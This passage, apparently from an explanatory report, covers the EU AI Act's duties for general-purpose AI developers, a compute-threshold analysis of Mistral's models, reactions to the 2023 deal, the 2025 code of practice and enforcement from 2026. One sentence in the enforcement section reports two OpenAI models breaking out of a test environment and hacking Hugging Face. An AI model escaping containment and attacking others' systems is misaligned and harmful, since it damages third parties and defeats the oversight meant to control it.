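France kept resisting after the deal. On 11 December President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. French officials then sought better protection for developers' trade secrets but found too few allies. Germany announced its support for the text at the end of January, and the member states' ambassadors approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

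### What the Act requires of model developers

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online edition of the law, sets out four duties for the developer of any general-purpose AI model:

- write technical documentation that covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies building on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
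- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have refused to let others use their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The second duty fills the gap in the 2021 proposal by letting a company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model demand the information it needs.

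Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, according to the official text reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

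The Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties on the list, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. For a model to qualify, its developer must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same ceiling applies to developers that withhold documents or refuse access to a model for evaluation. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the ceiling is therefore €15 million, which can be much more than 3% of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, but this ceiling gives some support to Mensch's complaint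 that rules weigh more on small companies.

Codes of practice remained one way to show compliance, as in the Spanish presidency's November draft, but only until official European standards exist. Signing a code has another advantage, because the Commission takes commitments under it into account when setting a fine.

### What the threshold meant for Mistral

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, this gives:

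6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold. To reach it, the developer would have to train the same model on some 24 trillion tokens. The basic duties would still apply, though. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* reports that the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video.

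Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters and would have had to be trained on around 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. On the day the negotiators finished, Mistral released a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, which combines eight expert models. Even at a generous count of 56 billion parameters, it would have needed about 30 trillion tokens. Neither model can have come close to the threshold. Mistral had released both under a free licence, so the open-source exception would also have covered them.

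*Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a survey by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2, released that July, is 2.1 × 10^25, the same as for GPT-4. Epoch AI rates both Mistral figures as low-precision, so Mistral Large may or may not have crossed the 10^25 threshold, but Mistral Large 2 probably did. Cédric O's point that smaller companies would reach the threshold was therefore probably true of Mistral within a year of the deal.

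The open-source exception would not have applied to these two models, because Mistral kept the first closed and restricted commercial use of the second. Euronews' *What to know about Mistral's new model* (2026) places Mistral Large 4 in the race between American and Chinese open models. An open licence is unlikely to exempt it either, because its predecessors suggest it is probably above the threshold, and models above the threshold have to meet every duty in the stricter tier.

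Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier, and its listed criteria include capabilities, number of users and access to tools. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, the Commission considers training compute the most suitable measure for now but an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The European AI Forum and Aleph Alpha had raised much the same objection in October 2023.

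### Compared with the Parliament's text and the non-paper

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Non-paper, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | One set of duties for all foundation models | One model card for each foundation model | Basic duties for all, more for systemic-risk models |
| Documentation | Extensive, available for ten years after release | Contents according to developers' best practices | Minimum contents fixed in the law |
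| Duty to reduce risks | All developers | None | Developers of systemic-risk models |
| Training data | Data governance for all; summary of copyrighted material for generative AI | Not among the suggested contents of the card | Copyright policy and public summary of training content for all |
| Role of codes | No substitute for the legal duties | A substitute for legal duties | One way to show compliance |
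| Penalty at the start | Legal sanctions | Bad publicity | Fines, after a transition period |

For most developers, the Act's requirements are closer to the non-paper than to the Parliament's text. Much of the required documentation is what a thorough model card would contain, and the Act omits the Parliament's general duties on risk reduction, interpretability and quality management. The legal force of the requirements is closer to what the Parliament wanted, because they are in the law itself and the Commission can impose fines without waiting for repeated breaches.

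The final Act goes further than the Parliament did in two places. The public summary must cover training content in general, not only copyrighted material. Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents, a duty that was not in the Parliament's list for foundation models.

### Reactions to the deal

Philip Fox, an analyst at KIRA, the centre Daniel Privitera heads, stressed that developers would have to follow binding rules "instead of a mere voluntary commitment". In *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), he called this the right step but saw gaps. His description is accurate, but it gives little idea of how demanding the rules are.

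VentureBeat wrote that Mistral "seems to have succeeded in its lobbying efforts", because the deal gave open-source models broad exemptions. That was a reasonable judgement in December 2023, when Mistral was best known for small models that anyone could download. But the exemption covers only documentation, and within days of the deal Mistral was also selling access to a closed model, Mistral Medium. Mistral also didn't get the rules on applications instead of models that it had asked for.

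VentureBeat also reported that Mistral raised $415 million within days of the deal, at a valuation of about $2 billion. Its investors evidently did not expect the Act to kill the company, as O had warned it could. But they had probably agreed most of the terms before they knew the outcome, so the timing is only limited evidence of what they thought of the deal.

Philipp Hacker welcomed the agreement in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (Hacker, 2023) as a sign that the EU could still be a major force in technology regulation. Three days later, on Verfassungsblog, he called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless". He wanted every developer to secure its models and test them for illegal content, and argued that models trained with around 10^24 operations already posed significant risks. He cited a new study that estimated compliance for such models would cost only about 1% of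 total development costs.

Hacker's criticism of the lower tier is convincing. Under the Act, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example must describe its tests but does not have to fix the problems they reveal. His remedy for open models was much harsher than anything the Parliament had voted for. He suggested prohibiting full open-source release above a threshold such as 10^23 operations until researchers knew how to build safety features that users could not remove. That would have stopped the developer in the example from releasing its model as open source, and it would have threatened Mistral's business at the time far more than the Act did.

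Industry was less hostile to the deal than the autumn's lobbying might suggest. The European AI Forum welcomed the legal certainty, while SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* describes the technology sector as ambivalent and partly critical of the "last-minute" rules for foundation models. Neither Campos nor SaferAI appears to have published a reaction to it.

### The code of practice, Campos and Mistral

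The code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail needed to apply the general duties for systemic-risk models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the safety and security chapter is for systemic-risk models.

Campos said in his August 2025 talk that drafting the code took ten months and four drafts, with nine expert chairs and more than ten workshops for model developers. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio and Privitera, who had both publicly opposed the non-paper in November 2023. Campos named the research organisations METR and RAND as participants but did not claim that SaferAI took part in the drafting. He said that SaferAI had earlier published a risk management framework and that the code had since "largely improved upon" it. Any resemblance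 between the framework and the code is weak evidence of influence, because both borrow from practices that older industries already share.

Campos considered the code a major success and gave much of the credit to the experts who had drafted it. He also expected it to stop each company from choosing which risks to examine. All signatories with systemic-risk models must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They must also estimate how large each risk is. Campos gave the hypothetical example of a developer telling the AI Office that, with its safeguards in place, there was a 1 to 10% chance of someone using the model to kill more than a thousand people.

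He thought the largest change would be inside the companies. Under the code, a developer needs an executive who answers for each risk, a committee that oversees the risks and an internal audit function that can criticise how others manage them. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret these roles, with a checklist for developers.

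His main criticism was that protection for whistleblowers, which had been in three drafts, was missing from the last. He called this one of the code's biggest failures and suspected that pressure from companies had caused it, but said he was not sure. He also regretted that the public would probably not see the risk estimates. He expected the EU alone to struggle to make the worst companies manage risk properly, and thought the code would do more to improve the best ones.

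He said company representatives had told him that the code was a far higher priority for them than voluntary pledges such as those developers made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. He also recalled a test of the addresses that companies had set up for reporting vulnerabilities under voluntary commitments to the White House. Almost none of the companies fixed the reported problem. He did not mention the non-paper, and these are recollections rather than data, but they support the critics in the 2023 dispute who doubted that a code without sanctions would change much.

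Campos had an interest in the code he was judging, because stricter rules for developers would probably increase demand for SaferAI's work. SaferAI works on risk modelling and risk estimation, which the code requires, and it had co-written a risk management framework for G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi.

By the time the duties began to apply in August 2025, the signatories included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused to sign. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that had resisted rules on models in 2023, both signed the detailed guide to following those rules.

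Only weeks earlier, Mistral had joined the call, reported by MLex, for a two-year pause of the whole Act. The two decisions are compatible, since a company can want a law postponed and still choose the most predictable way to comply with it once it applies.

### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties applied from 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit started with 36 staff.

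The first test of the rules came in July 2026, before the powers to enforce them took effect, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The article also describes a new confidential channel through which people working with AI developers can report breaches. This makes up for part of what Campos thought the code had lost, although the channel does not by itself protect anyone from dismissal.

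The EU granted the pause Mistral wanted only for other parts of the law. An amending act of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not change the duties on models or the 10^25 threshold. For now, the EU is enforcing its rules on models while many of its rules on uses are delayed, which is the reverse of what France and Mistral asked for in 2023.

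The threshold may still change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments wanted it updated, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Campos said that chairs of the code had publicly suggested 10^26 instead. That change would remove Mistral Large 2 from the stricter tier, along with all but two of the models for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure.

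By November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, how these affected the EU and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, urged EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The newsletter does not name SaferAI as a signatory. The letter warned that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had objected to the non-paper's model cards for a similar reason.
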